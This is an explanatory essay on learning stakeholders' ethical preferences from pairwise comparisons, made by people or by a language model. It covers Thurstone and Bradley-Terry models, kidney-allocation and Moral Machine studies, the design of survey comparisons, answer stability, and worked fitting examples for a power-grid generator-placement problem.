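# Learning stakeholders' ethical preferences from pairwise comparisons, with people or a language model as the comparator

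## What it means to learn ethical preferences from pairwise choices

Preference elicitation means finding out what people value and recording it in a form that a computer can use. To elicit ethical preferences, researchers show someone two cases at a time, ask which is morally better, and fit a numerical model to the answers. Engineers can then use the model to predict how that person would judge new cases, or to test whether an automated system behaves as the person would want.

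A power company might use software to decide where to place small generators on the grid. One plan costs $40 million and brings reliable supply to 55 per cent of the neglected areas, the rural and poorer districts that suffer most from outages. Another costs $50 million and reaches 80 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this problem to try out a method of ethical testing. Someone who speaks for the neglected districts probably cannot rate each plan's fairness from 0 to 100, but she may have no trouble saying that the second plan is better. The method relies entirely on answers of that kind.

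The stakeholder is the person or group whose ethical preferences the exercise should capture. A scenario is a situation in which the system under test runs, such as one placement of generators. An outcome is the measured results of running a scenario, usually in simulation, written as a short list of numbers, such as (40, 55) for one placement and (50, 80) for another. A pairwise comparison is a question that shows two outcomes or cases and asks which is ethically preferable. The comparator answers that question and may be the stakeholder, another person or a language model. Utility is a score for an outcome, with higher scores for preferred outcomes. Nobody observes utility directly, so researchers infer it from the choices.

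The stakeholder compares outcomes rather than scenarios because outcomes are easier to judge. In the larger of the two grids that Parashar and colleagues tested, a scenario consists of 40 settings for where generators stand and how much reactive power each may supply, and hardly anyone could form a view about all of them. A person can form a view about the outcome, which has only four numbers: evenness of voltage, cost, coverage of under-served areas, and resilience.

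The wording of the question matters too. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that moral preferences concern harm to others and aim at impartiality. An ordinary consumer preference, by contrast, concerns what is good for the chooser. A resident of a neglected district might pick the more expensive plan because her own lights keep going out. Asking her which outcome is ethically preferable encourages her to set her own interest aside, but doesn't guarantee that she will.

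### From a judgment to a score

Each answer ranks two outcomes. Suppose a third plan costs $65 million and reaches 85 per cent of the neglected areas, and the stakeholder ranks it below the $50 million plan but above the $40 million one. Her answers now rank all three plans. In the basic model, a person prefers one case to another exactly when the first has higher utility, so the analyst can use any utilities that fall in the same order as her ranking. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 would work, and so would 100, 2 and 1, because the ranking doesn't show how far apart the plans are.

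Researchers can estimate how far apart two options lie on a scale from how much judges disagree or hesitate when comparing them. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone explained this with three crimes in *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values* (1927). If 90 per cent of judges call crime A worse than crime B, but only 55 per cent call B worse than C, then A and B are further apart in seriousness than B and C. Thurstone used a normal curve to convert such percentages into distances. A 90 per cent majority corresponds to about 1.28 units and a 55 per cent majority to about 0.13, so the first gap is roughly ten times the second.

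Those percentages can come from one person answering the same question many times or from many people answering it once, and the two are not interchangeable. *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, Thurstone's general statement of the method from the same year, applies primarily to a single observer. Extending it to a group requires a further assumption about how opinions are distributed, which Thurstone thought safe only if prejudices for or against particular features had not split the group. The absence of such a split is a strong assumption for a grid that serves both a data centre and a poor rural county.

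The resulting score has no natural zero or unit. Thurstone set the zero at vagrancy because the judges found it the least serious offence on the list, and took the spread of the judgments as the unit. Adding 100 to every score leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every score along with the assumed noise (the variation in answers that the scores do not explain). A score of 2 therefore does not mean that an outcome is twice as good as one with a score of 1. Nor can an analyst conclude that a stakeholder who gives an outcome a 2 cares more about it than one who gives it a 1. Adding up scores across people requires a common scale, and choosing that scale is an ethical decision.

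The utility model doesn't assume utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. Keswani and colleagues point out that a utility function can equally represent someone who gives weight to a patient's past misbehaviour. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. In that study, people chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. A 30-year-old with skin cancer in remission was chosen in 76.8 per cent of that patient's comparisons if the patient's drinking before diagnosis was one alcoholic drink a month, and in 43.5 per cent if it was five a day. Some respondents may have thought the heavy drinker less deserving, and others may have expected the transplant to do less good. A single score can fit both reasons, and the choices don't reveal which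 one a respondent had.

A utility cannot represent a consideration that is missing from the description of the case. A stakeholder may believe that the company owes one district better service because it ignored that district for thirty years. If the outcome lists only cost and current coverage, two plans that treat that district differently can look identical, and asking her to compare more plans will not add her reason to the model. Parashar and colleagues therefore assume that the full list of relevant measurements is available before testing starts, and they concede that an incomplete list can make the testing inaccurate.

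### Where the method comes from

Thurstone took the method from psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli such as weights and shades of grey, and dropped the need for a physical stimulus. People can compare the excellence of two handwriting samples even though no instrument measures excellence. Thurstone accepted in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that this leaves no objective criterion for calling any single judgment correct, and the percentages record how many judgments agree with one another.

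Thurstone applied the method to moral judgments almost at once. He gave 266 students at the University of Chicago a list of 19 offences, arranged in all 171 possible pairs, and told them to underline the more serious offence in each pair, even if they had to guess. On the resulting scale, every sex offence ranked above every property offence. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model, which uses a slightly different curve to link scores to choices. The Bradley-Terry model is now commonly used for this kind of work.

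The best-known modern case is the Moral Machine, an online survey about self-driving cars. Each question shows an unavoidable accident and asks the respondent to choose between two outcomes, such as hitting pedestrians or swerving and killing the passengers. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 40 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu and colleagues, 2017) fitted a separate preference model to each of 1.3 million respondents and combined the models into a system that could choose between outcomes in real time. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the same data but treats 137 countries as the voters, each with its own Bradley-Terry model.

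Work on kidney exchange brought the method closer to an actual allocation system. In an exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and an algorithm picks the swaps. Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people which facts about a patient ought to count. They then had 289 others judge all 28 pairs of eight patient profiles, and used scores fitted to those judgments only to break ties between solutions with the same number of transplants. In simulation, the exact scores mattered little beyond the ordering they implied. That is reassuring for tie-breaking, but the exact scores would matter in a system that trades one good against another. The respondents were paid online workers, and the researchers presented the study as a proof of concept that would need input from doctors, policymakers and patients before anyone adopted its scores. A follow-up, *Aligning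 with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), reports that the pooled scores hid a great deal of variation between respondents.

The food-donation project in *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) most resembles the grid problem. A Pittsburgh nonprofit, 412 Food Rescue, matches surplus food to charities, and 20 per cent of the charities were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to needier places would be fairer but would lengthen volunteers' drives. Lee and colleagues worked for over a year with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff. Of the 23 participants who started, 15 completed every individual session. Participants answered pairwise comparisons, could also write explicit scoring rules, and chose whichever of the two resulting models represented them better. For each donation, every person's model ranked the possible recipients, and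 the Borda rule, a points system, combined the rankings. On historical data, the algorithm spread donations more equitably than the human dispatchers had, without loss of efficiency. The people who answered the questions were stakeholders in the service, unlike those in the kidney study and, for the most part, the Moral Machine.

### The steps, in order

Whatever the subject, the work runs through the same steps.

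1. Choose what to measure and which outcomes to show. For the grid this means settling on cost and coverage, and perhaps resilience, and then finding plans that differ on them in ways that matter.
2. Ask the comparator which of two outcomes is ethically preferable, and record the answer.
3. Fit a utility to all the answers so far.
4. Pick the next pair, either at random or by active selection, which means choosing the comparison from what earlier answers have left uncertain. Then return to step 2.
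5. Check the fitted utility against choices, including some that played no part in the fitting.

Small studies can skip the fourth step by asking about every pair. Eight patient profiles make only 28 pairs, but a hundred grid plans would make 4,950, more than any stakeholder would answer. The fifth step is easy to neglect because a fitting program returns scores whether or not they describe anyone's preferences. Thurstone checked his scale, but only against the data he had used to build it. The scale implied that 83 per cent of the students would call seduction worse than forgery, and 82 per cent had done so. For some other pairs, the implied and actual figures differed by as much as 8 or 9 percentage points.

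### Why let a language model answer

Because human answers are slow and expensive, some researchers now give the comparisons to a large language model. They write down the stakeholder's values as a criterion, for example "put coverage of neglected areas first and cost second", and the model applies it to each pair. Parashar and colleagues cite cost and the difficulty of finding unbiased experts in fields that few people have studied. Parashar also cited fatigue, telling MIT News in *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* (2026) that a human evaluator can become inconsistent after hundreds or thousands of scenarios. These are good reasons to want a substitute, but they don't establish that a given model is a faithful one, because a model can be perfectly consistent while applying values that the stakeholder does not hold.

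### What someone prefers and what is right

What the stakeholder prefers, what the language model prefers, and what is right are separate questions that need different evidence. It is easy to answer one and report the result as an answer to another.

A stakeholder's own choices are the evidence for what she prefers. For a language model, "prefers" is only shorthand for the option it selects more often, which depends on the instructions. If the model is given an explicit rule about coverage and cost, its choices mostly show whether it can apply the rule. If it is told only to pick the fairer plan, it has to rely on its training for a meaning of "fairer", which may not be what the stakeholder meant. Researchers also study the moral judgments of language models for their own sake. Such a study could find that a model tends to choose the cheaper plan without giving the power company any information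 about the people on its grid.

Neither kind of evidence settles what is right. Thurstone was careful to write of seriousness "as judged", and he allowed that the students might be quite wrong by some other standard. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that later work has been less careful. Awad described the Moral Machine as purely descriptive, yet he and some of his co-authors also proposed using its data to automate decisions. LaCroix argues that researchers who score an algorithm by its agreement with the survey are using opinion data as a proxy for moral facts, and that the score measures only how close the algorithm comes to average opinion.

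Noothigattu and colleagues can reply that society has no agreed ethical principles to program in, so aggregating people's views is a workable alternative. That is a reasonable case for a decision procedure but a weak one for calling the result ethical. It also leaves open whose views should count, a problem that *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises about this very system. Lee and colleagues make a narrower claim that is easier to defend. They argue that people affected by a service should have a say in how it runs, which can be true even when those people are mistaken. Parashar and colleagues decline to judge whether any criterion is correct. In the grid example, then, the company can learn from a faithful model of the stakeholder that she would spend the extra $10 million, but her choices don't establish whether the other customers ought to pay it.

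## Designing the comparisons and checking that people answer consistently

Before fitting a score to stakeholders' choices, researchers have to decide what each comparison will show and check whether people would give the same answers a week later. Much of the evidence on both points comes from kidney-allocation studies such as Freedman and colleagues'. The participants had nothing at stake, unlike a resident of a neglected district, so the results are only a rough guide to what a grid study would find.

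### What to show

An attribute is a fact that describes each option, such as the cost of a plan. The simplest way to choose attributes is to ask people what matters before showing them any pairs. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewing 20 Americans about choosing between transplant patients. Almost everyone volunteered that age was relevant, and almost everyone ruled out race, gender and religion. They disagreed about whether criminal records should count, and most thought the number of hours a patient could work after the transplant should not.

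People can agree that an attribute matters and still mean different things by it. Some interviewees saw time on the waiting list as a sign of urgency, others as a measure of suffering so far, and others as a place in a queue that the hospital ought to respect. Similarly, "coverage of neglected areas" may make one stakeholder think of households and another think of clinics. The screen should therefore show the exact quantity that the simulator measures, such as the share of households in the poorest districts that have reliable supply.

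The range of each attribute affects what the choices can reveal. One interviewee ignored a gap of two years in waiting time but acted on a gap of five years in life expectancy. If every grid plan cost between $49 million and $50 million, a stakeholder would probably ignore cost, and the fitted model would wrongly suggest that she doesn't care about money. Ranges that are too wide produce lopsided pairs that anyone could answer. The briefing can also distort how people judge an attribute. After interviewers mentioned that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average, several participants counted waiting time only once it fell within that range. Every stakeholder should get the same briefing, and the analyst should keep a copy of it with the data.

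There is no firm limit on how many attributes to show. The kidney studies used between three and eight. Showing more attributes makes it less likely that something important is missing, but people may not use all of them. Half of the interviewees applied cut-offs or otherwise transformed the numbers, and many ignored small differences to make the decision manageable. The larger grid problem has four measurements, which is within the range that people have coped with.

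### How to ask

In the kidney studies, researchers usually ask who *should* get the organ. "Whom would you give it to?" invites people to predict their own behaviour, including any favouritism they would not defend. Saying whether the answer concerns one case or a general rule also helps. Keswani and colleagues asked their interviewees to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was writing allocation rules. When later asked how they had made their choices, many described the policy they would recommend rather than how they had chosen. A grid question might read: "Considering everyone the grid serves, which of these two outcomes is ethically preferable?"

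McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision Modeling*, point out that the order of the questions and the set of options both influence the preferences people express. The usual remedy is to randomise. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, randomly swapped the two patients between left and right and shuffled the rows of attributes, keeping the same row order for both patients in a pair. This spreads any position bias (a tendency to choose an option because it is shown first or second) evenly over the options and makes repeated questions harder to recognise. But a person may change her answer because the layout changed, so the software should record the layout of every question.

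Attention checks are questions with an obvious answer. Boerstler and colleagues put two into every session, each with a patient whose life the transplant would shorten by years, and discarded any session in which the participant got either wrong. A check for grid plans could pair a $60 million plan that reaches nobody with a $40 million plan that reaches 80 per cent of the neglected areas. The answer must be obvious on every ethical view, because a check that penalised someone for preferring a cheap plan with low coverage, for example, would remove people for their values.

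People can fail a check without being careless. In *Guidance or Misdirection?*, Genie, Reed and Ozdemir (2026) offered 626 heart-failure patients a choice between no device and two medical devices that carried risks and had no benefits, and more than half (340) chose a device. Some may have assumed that no doctor would offer a useless device. A failure rate that high points to a problem with the question, and a practice question at the start is an easy way to catch it. The survey in *Benefit-Risk Trade-offs and Patient Preferences for Therapy Selection in Ulcerative Colitis* included a practice question, a repeated question and a check in which one treatment was clearly better.

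### Letting people decline to choose

Most surveys make people choose one of the two options, but McElfresh and colleagues tested what happens when they don't have to. They gave 15 kidney-allocation questions to two groups and let one group also answer "flip a coin". The 62 people in that group chose the coin in 275 of their 930 answers, about 30 per cent.

The researchers then asked whether forced choices would split the votes the same way. When people could opt for a coin flip, 11 per cent of the answers that named a patient went to the less popular one. In the other group, where 60 people had to choose, the figure was 17 per cent. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient would have predicted 23 per cent. So forcing people to choose was not equivalent to leaving out the undecided or to letting them pick at random. If the two groups were otherwise alike, people who would have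 flipped a coin chose the popular patient roughly 70 per cent of the time when they had to choose, which suggests a weaker leaning than that of people who chose willingly.

A forced choice doesn't record that difference in strength, the reason for the choice, or any sign that the person was torn. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) went back to the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews to look for hesitation, self-correction and discomfort, and found at least one of these in 18. After picking a patient, one participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

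Flanigan and Si also simulated people who cared about five attributes to different degrees. When torn or indifferent, these simulated people flipped a coin, chose by their most important attribute, or favoured the option most like themselves. When a program treated every answer as a real preference, its estimates of the attributes' importance were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Its decisions were still nearly as good on average. The errors therefore matter most when someone wants to use the estimates themselves, for example to report how much a community values coverage relative to cost.

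The arguments against letting people opt out of a comparison are that they may do so to avoid effort and that a real planner has to choose something. They may also opt out inconsistently. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, the share who opted out rose from 3.9 to 7.9 per cent when the same question was repeated, and few opted out both times. But Flanigan and Si found in simulations that recording indecision can speed up learning considerably, because it shows where the options are close or in conflict.

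A sensible compromise is to offer two buttons, "equally good" and "cannot decide", and then ask which plan the stakeholder would pick if one had to be built. The buttons should be separate because she may be indifferent between two plans with nearly the same cost and coverage, but torn between the poorest county and the one with the only hospital. Survey designers have little evidence to guide the exact wording. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared phrases such as "Both patients are too similar" and "Neither patient deserves the kidney", but only on language models, which rarely chose any of them.

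### Comparisons or ratings

Ratings can show how strongly a stakeholder prefers one plan to another, such as 80 against 35, but they are hard to compare because people use scales differently, and the same person may use one differently on another day. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) describes an image-quality project that needed eight extra experiments to bring the ratings from seven sessions onto one scale. In a pairwise comparison, the stakeholder only picks the better option, so there is no rating scale to align.

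Studies that tried both ratings and comparisons on the same material mostly favour comparisons. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judging animated gestures agreed with one another more when they compared two clips than when they rated them, and they took 25 seconds per judgment instead of 31. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also reports higher agreement for comparisons of image captions. To make the test fair, the researchers converted each person's ratings into comparisons and left out ties, which if anything should have raised the measured agreement for ratings.

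These results are useful but don't settle the matter for ethics, because they concern agreement between different people about quality. Stakeholders in a grid may disagree for good reasons, so it matters more whether each person answers consistently. *Using willingness-to-pay to establish patient preferences for cancer testing in primary care* comes closer to measuring this. When researchers repeated the survey, 47 of 48 people gave the same yes-or-no answer about whether they would have a test. Only 25 of 43 chose the same band for how much they would pay, and 14 of 42 gave the same exact amount. The contrast exaggerates the advantage of simple choices, because nearly everyone wanted the test and answers match by chance far more often when there are only two options.

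There is also evidence for asking people to rate options instead of choosing between them. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) compares choices between risky options with valuations, in which people state what an option is worth to them. Its statistical analysis implies that valuations are more precise, provided that people have the same underlying preferences under both methods. This makes sense because a number contains more information than a choice. Ten ratings order all 45 pairs of ten plans, while ten choices settle only ten pairs directly.

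Comparisons are still the better default for a stakeholder who cannot put a number on fairness. Where an attribute has a familiar unit, a few valuations can show how strong a preference is, which the comparisons leave out. The interviewer might ask how expensive the 80 per cent plan would have to be before the stakeholder switched to the cheaper one. Her figure will probably be unstable, as the payments for cancer tests were, but even a rough figure distinguishes a mild preference from a strong one.

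### How often people repeat their answers

Almost all surveys of moral preferences ask each question once. To find out what that leaves out, Boerstler and colleagues asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another to judge 60 kidney scenarios in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Most scenarios were random, but six appeared in every session, once per session in Study One and twice in Study Two. The researchers designed three of the six to be uncontroversial and three controversial.

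They measured repeat stability, which is how often a person gives her most frequent answer when the same comparison is repeated. Someone who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 has a stability of 80 per cent, and the lowest possible value is 50 per cent.

In Study Two the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, years on the waiting list, working hours after the transplant and obesity. The six repeated pairs gave these results:

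| Repeated pair | Answers for the more popular patient | Average repeat stability | Median time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% | 5 seconds |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% | 5 seconds |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% | 6 seconds |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% | 7 seconds |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% | 7 seconds |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% | 6 seconds |

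Results were similar in Study One, where the attributes included child dependents, drinking and past crimes. Stability was about 99 per cent on the uncontroversial pairs and between 90 and 95 per cent on the pairs meant to be controversial, although only one of those divided people.

The averages hide large differences between individuals. Some people in Study Two split their answers to a controversial pair evenly, and only 5 of 52 never changed an answer to any of the six repeated pairs. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only participants who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers, which left 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two. They may have been more careful than those who dropped out.

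A stability of 86 per cent is also less consistent than it sounds, because someone who gives her usual answer 86 per cent of the time will give matching answers on two random occasions only about 76 per cent of the time. That is close to the 70.8 per cent that *Experience and rationality under risk* reports for repeated choices between gambles that people found almost equally attractive. Moral judgments in other formats vary to a similar degree. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked people three times, about a week apart, about sacrificing some people to save others, and Boerstler and colleagues put the share who changed sides at 8 to 20 per cent.

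A larger follow-up by much of the same team, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), supports the kidney result. The study covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions in which they compared patients described by eight attributes. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven attributes favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

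### Why answers change

The response times in Study Two suggest that people did not change their answers out of carelessness. If they had changed them because they were rushing, leaving out the quick answers should have raised stability, but stability was 93.1 per cent for all repeated questions and 92.1 per cent for those that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, people were slower when they departed from their usual choice. For the most evenly split pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds on those answers and 9.1 seconds on their usual ones.

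The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either. In one uncontroversial pair the patients differed on all five attributes, as they did in every controversial pair, and stability was still 99 per cent. Unlike in the controversial pairs, most of those differences favoured the same patient.

The better explanation is that people waver when the options are close for them. Boerstler and colleagues fitted patient scores separately for each participant and found that a larger gap between two patients went with more stable answers on the controversial pairs, with a correlation of 0.43. This result is partly circular because the fit included the repeated questions, so wavering on a pair could itself make the gap smaller. In the follow-up, Keswani and colleagues fitted scores only to the questions that did not repeat, and answers were still less stable on difficult pairs.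 They also found that people whose choices drew on more attributes changed their answers more often.

Close pairs reveal the most about where a stakeholder would trade cost for coverage, but they also get the least reliable answers. A fitting method can account for this noise only if someone has measured it.

Changing a few answers can also produce a different overall model. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate model on each session and compared the predictions. In Study Two, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6 per cent of all possible pairs, surprisingly little more than the 73.4 per cent for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement came from fitting each model to only 60 answers, since models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time.

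### What people do while they choose

In interviews by Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, participants explained their choices aloud. These explanations help show what people are thinking when they change an answer, which clicks alone cannot show. Each participant judged three pairs, two of which came from the controversial set in the stability study.

Four of the 20 participants changed their minds, while explaining their reasoning, about whether an attribute mattered. One had said that working hours should not count but, when given a pair to compare, began to treat them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant and gave them weight. Two others changed their views on dependents when the interviewer asked for their reasons.

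Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgments. Some wanted information missing from the description and said it might change their choice. Missing information is one explanation for unstable answers. If the screen doesn't give a dependent's age, a participant may imagine a toddler on Monday and a teenager on Thursday, and choose differently even though their values haven't changed. A grid stakeholder could do the same if the screen leaves out a district's population.

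The participants also used different strategies for the same pair. In one comparison, patient A would gain 10 years of life and had a dependent, while patient B would gain 20 years and had none. One participant found the choice very hard and picked B for the extra years. Another thought the good and bad points cancelled out and picked A, who had waited longer. Others gave each patient points for every advantage. One treated having dependents as a yes-or-no matter, reasoning that losing a parent is terrible whether it happens to one child or two. Most said that weighing the attributes described their approach well, but they could only say which weights were larger, not give figures.

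Twenty people with three pairs each are too few to estimate how common any of this is, and talking to an interviewer may have led some of them to reconsider. The interviews do show that people sometimes change their minds, and that repeating a comparison and recording only the click is not enough to tell reconsideration from distraction.

### Error or reflection

Whether a changed answer is a mistake depends on why it changed. If a stakeholder misread a cost because she was tired, she made an error, and the analyst should try to remove its influence. If she changed her answer because she realised that the cheaper plan leaves a clinic without power, the new answer is a better record of her values. If she values the two plans about equally, she can choose either on different days without contradicting herself. Boerstler and colleagues add that even when the chooser is indifferent, the patients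 still care which option is chosen. The same is true of people in the districts on a grid.

These explanations were hard to separate in the follow-up. The 147 people with the steadiest answers and models relied more on their favourite attribute as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or they may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. Another 153 people were unstable on both measures and kept changing how much importance they gave each attribute. They spent less time on each answer than people whose answers varied but whose models stayed roughly the same, so haste may explain more of their instability. Keswani and colleagues concluded that an individual's choices alone, even over several sessions, could not show which explanation applied.

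When a stakeholder answers the same comparison differently across sessions, the order of her answers can suggest why. If she picks the cheaper plan in the first session and the wider-reaching plan every time afterwards, she has probably changed her mind. If she goes back and forth, she is more likely to be torn, indifferent or distracted. In either case, the analyst should show her both answers and ask which she stands by and why. This should wait until after the last session, because someone who knows she is being tested for consistency may start repeating her earlier answers just to be consistent. A later answer should replace the earlier one if she has a reason for it, but not merely because it is later, since she may have been tired when she gave it.

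### A design for the grid

The power company could start with a pilot. Keswani and colleagues tried 17 pairs on 67 people and kept six, on which the answers ranged from broad agreement to an even split. Two clear pairs and four close ones would be a good mix for the grid, because the clear pairs test whether the stakeholder understands the task and the close ones measure how much she wavers.

Each of the six pairs should appear twice per session, in different halves and with the sides swapped, over three sessions. The first two sessions can be two days apart and the third about a week later. Ten sessions is too many, given the dropout in the stability study. A session of 40 questions would contain 12 repeats, two attention checks and 26 new pairs. It would take about 15 minutes at the pace of the follow-up, where 60 questions took about 22 minutes. A few of the new pairs should be the same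 for everyone and be left out of the fitting, so that the company can test the finished model on them. *Preferences of women for maternal healthcare services in low-income and middle-income countries* describes this practice in health surveys.

Six showings per pair is about the minimum. Repeat stability is the share of showings on which a person gives their most frequent answer, so chance inflates it when there are few repeats. Someone who answers by flipping a coin will average 75 per cent over two showings, 66 per cent over six and 59 per cent over twenty. The company therefore can't distinguish a stability of 75 per cent from a single retest from random answering.

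The rules for stopping should be in place before the first session:

- **Clear pairs.** These produce 12 answers per stakeholder. Two or more departures from her usual choices should halt her sessions until someone has talked to her. A person with 99 per cent stability would trigger this less than once in a hundred times.
- **Close pairs.** These produce 24 answers, of which about 21 would match her usual choices if she resembled the kidney participants. Below 18, she is not far from the 16 that coin flipping would give. The analyst should treat those pairs as near-ties and ask her what is missing from the descriptions. If most stakeholders fall below 18, the study should stop until the company has revised the attributes or the wording.
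- **Attention checks.** One failure should remove the session. If a large share of people fail the same check, the company should rewrite the question before collecting more data.

These cut-offs are rules of thumb based on the kidney results, and a company should tighten them when more depends on the outcome. Boerstler and colleagues accept that 80 to 90 per cent stability may be good enough for some purposes, but they argue against using surveys that never repeat a question to set policy on matters as serious as organ allocation. The stability figure is also worth keeping for any later test of a language model, since no model can be relied on to match a stakeholder's answers more often than she repeats them herself.

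## Fitting a score to noisy choices

Suppose a stakeholder has compared the same two grid plans ten times. Plan A costs $50 million and reaches 80 per cent of the neglected areas, plan B costs $40 million and reaches 55 per cent, and she chose A eight times and B twice. Someone who always picked the plan with the higher utility would have given the same answer every time, so a fixed score for each plan is not enough to describe her. Random-utility models add an error to each score. On every occasion, she picks the plan whose utility plus error is larger:

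choose A if u(A) + e(A) > u(B) + e(B)

Here u is the utility, which stays fixed, and e is the error, which changes from one answer to the next. She chooses A whenever the difference between the errors, e(B) − e(A), is smaller than the utility gap, u(A) − u(B). When the gap is zero, she is equally likely to pick either plan, and as it grows, her chance of picking A rises towards 100 per cent. The error includes everything that affects her answer but is missing from the utilities, such as a misread figure, a passing mood or a real doubt.

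### The Bradley-Terry and Thurstone formulas

How fast that chance rises depends on the distribution of the errors. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, set out the two usual assumptions. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a lopsided bell curve, the result is the logistic formula of the Bradley-Terry model:

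P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If the errors follow a normal distribution, as Thurstone assumed, the result is the probit formula. When each plan's error has standard deviation λ, the difference between two independent errors has standard deviation √2 × λ, so

P(A over B) = Φ((u(A) − u(B)) / (√2 × λ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z.

The analyst works backwards from the choices to the gap. If a stakeholder chooses A in 8 of 10 answers, the odds of choosing A are 8 to 2. In the logistic formula, these odds are the exponential of the gap, so the gap is ln(8/2), or about 1.39. In the probit formula, 80 per cent of the standard normal distribution lies below 0.84, so the gap is 0.84 × √2 × λ, or about 1.19λ. With λ set to 1, one program would report 1.39 and another 1.19 for the same ten answers, but these results differ only in their units.

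The logistic and probit formulas make similar predictions. If she picks plan A over plan B 80 per cent of the time, and B over plan C 80 per cent of the time, the logistic formula predicts that she will pick A over C 94 per cent of the time, and the probit formula predicts 95 per cent. It would take a couple of thousand answers to tell which formula was right, so analysts usually choose whichever makes the calculation easier.

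### The likelihood of a set of choices

The likelihood of a set of choices is the probability, under the model, of getting exactly those answers. If the answers are independent once the utilities are fixed, the analyst multiplies their probabilities together. For the ten answers about A and B, with p as the probability of choosing A, the likelihood is

p^8 × (1 − p)^2

The likelihood is largest at p = 0.8, so 80 per cent is the natural estimate. It is about 0.0067 there, compared with 0.00098 at p = 0.5. Her answers are therefore about seven times as probable under a score gap of 1.39 as under complete indifference.

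The stakeholder's eight choices of A in ten answers are weak evidence of how strongly she prefers it. A standard 95 per cent interval for her chance of choosing A runs from 44 to 97 per cent, which puts the logistic gap between −0.23 and 3.66 and the probit gap between −0.20λ and 2.77λ. She may prefer A overwhelmingly, or she may slightly prefer B. If she had chosen A in 80 of 100 answers, the logistic gap would lie between about 0.9 and 1.9. Both intervals assume that she judges the pair afresh each time. If she remembers her earlier answers and repeats them, ten answers contain less information than they seem to.

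Unanimous answers cause a different problem. If she had chosen A all ten times, the likelihood would keep rising as the gap grew, so the maximum-likelihood estimate of the gap would be infinite. This will happen often, because people almost always answer clear pairs the same way and most pairs in an elicitation appear only once. The usual remedy is to add a prior or a penalty that counts against very large gaps.

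Comparisons with other plans also help to determine the gap between A and B. Suppose plan C costs $65 million and reaches 85 per cent, and she chooses A over C in 7 of 10 answers and C over B in 7 of 10. The likelihood is now a product of 30 terms. With B's score set to zero, the best logistic scores are 1.51 for A and 0.76 for C. Under these scores, she would choose A over B 82 per cent of the time, A over C 68 per cent and C over B 68 per cent, close to the 80, 70 and 70 per cent in her answers. The answers about C have increased the gap between A and B from 1.39 to 1.51. At the best fit, the expected number of times she chooses each plan equals the number of times she did choose it (15 for A, 10 for C and 5 for B), which is an easy way to check that the fitting program has finished.

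### From scoring plans to scoring outcomes

Separate scores for A, B and C are no help with a plan she has never seen. To predict her choices about new plans, the analyst has to make utility depend on the measured outcome. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

u = a × coverage − b × cost

Fitting this to the same 30 answers gives a weight of 0.93 for every ten percentage points of coverage and 0.81 for every $10 million. A new plan D, which costs $45 million and reaches 70 per cent, scores 0.99 more than B, so the logistic formula predicts she will choose D over B 73 per cent of the time.

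The ratio of the weights is easier to explain than the weights themselves. Ten points of coverage are worth about $11.4 million to her. At that rate, she would stop preferring an 80 per cent plan to plan B once the 80 per cent plan cost about $69 million. If she tells the interviewer she would switch at about $50 million, either the weighted sum is wrong or she has trouble putting a price on coverage, and it is worth finding out which.

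Most work on moral preferences uses a weighted sum, as Keswani and colleagues note. In a weighted sum, each attribute adds its own amount to the total, whatever the other attributes are. It is doubtful that ethical judgments work this way. For example, the number of dependents might count for more when a kidney patient is young, and a grid stakeholder might care a lot about the first 50 per cent of coverage and much less about the last 10. Many of the people interviewed about kidneys used cut-offs, which a weighted sum cannot represent. A good fit to three plans would not be reassuring either, because two weights can reproduce any two gaps between three plans unless the plans lie on a line.

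An analyst who suspects a particular bend or cut-off can add a term for it. A Gaussian process is useful when nobody knows the shape in advance.

### The Gaussian-process preference model

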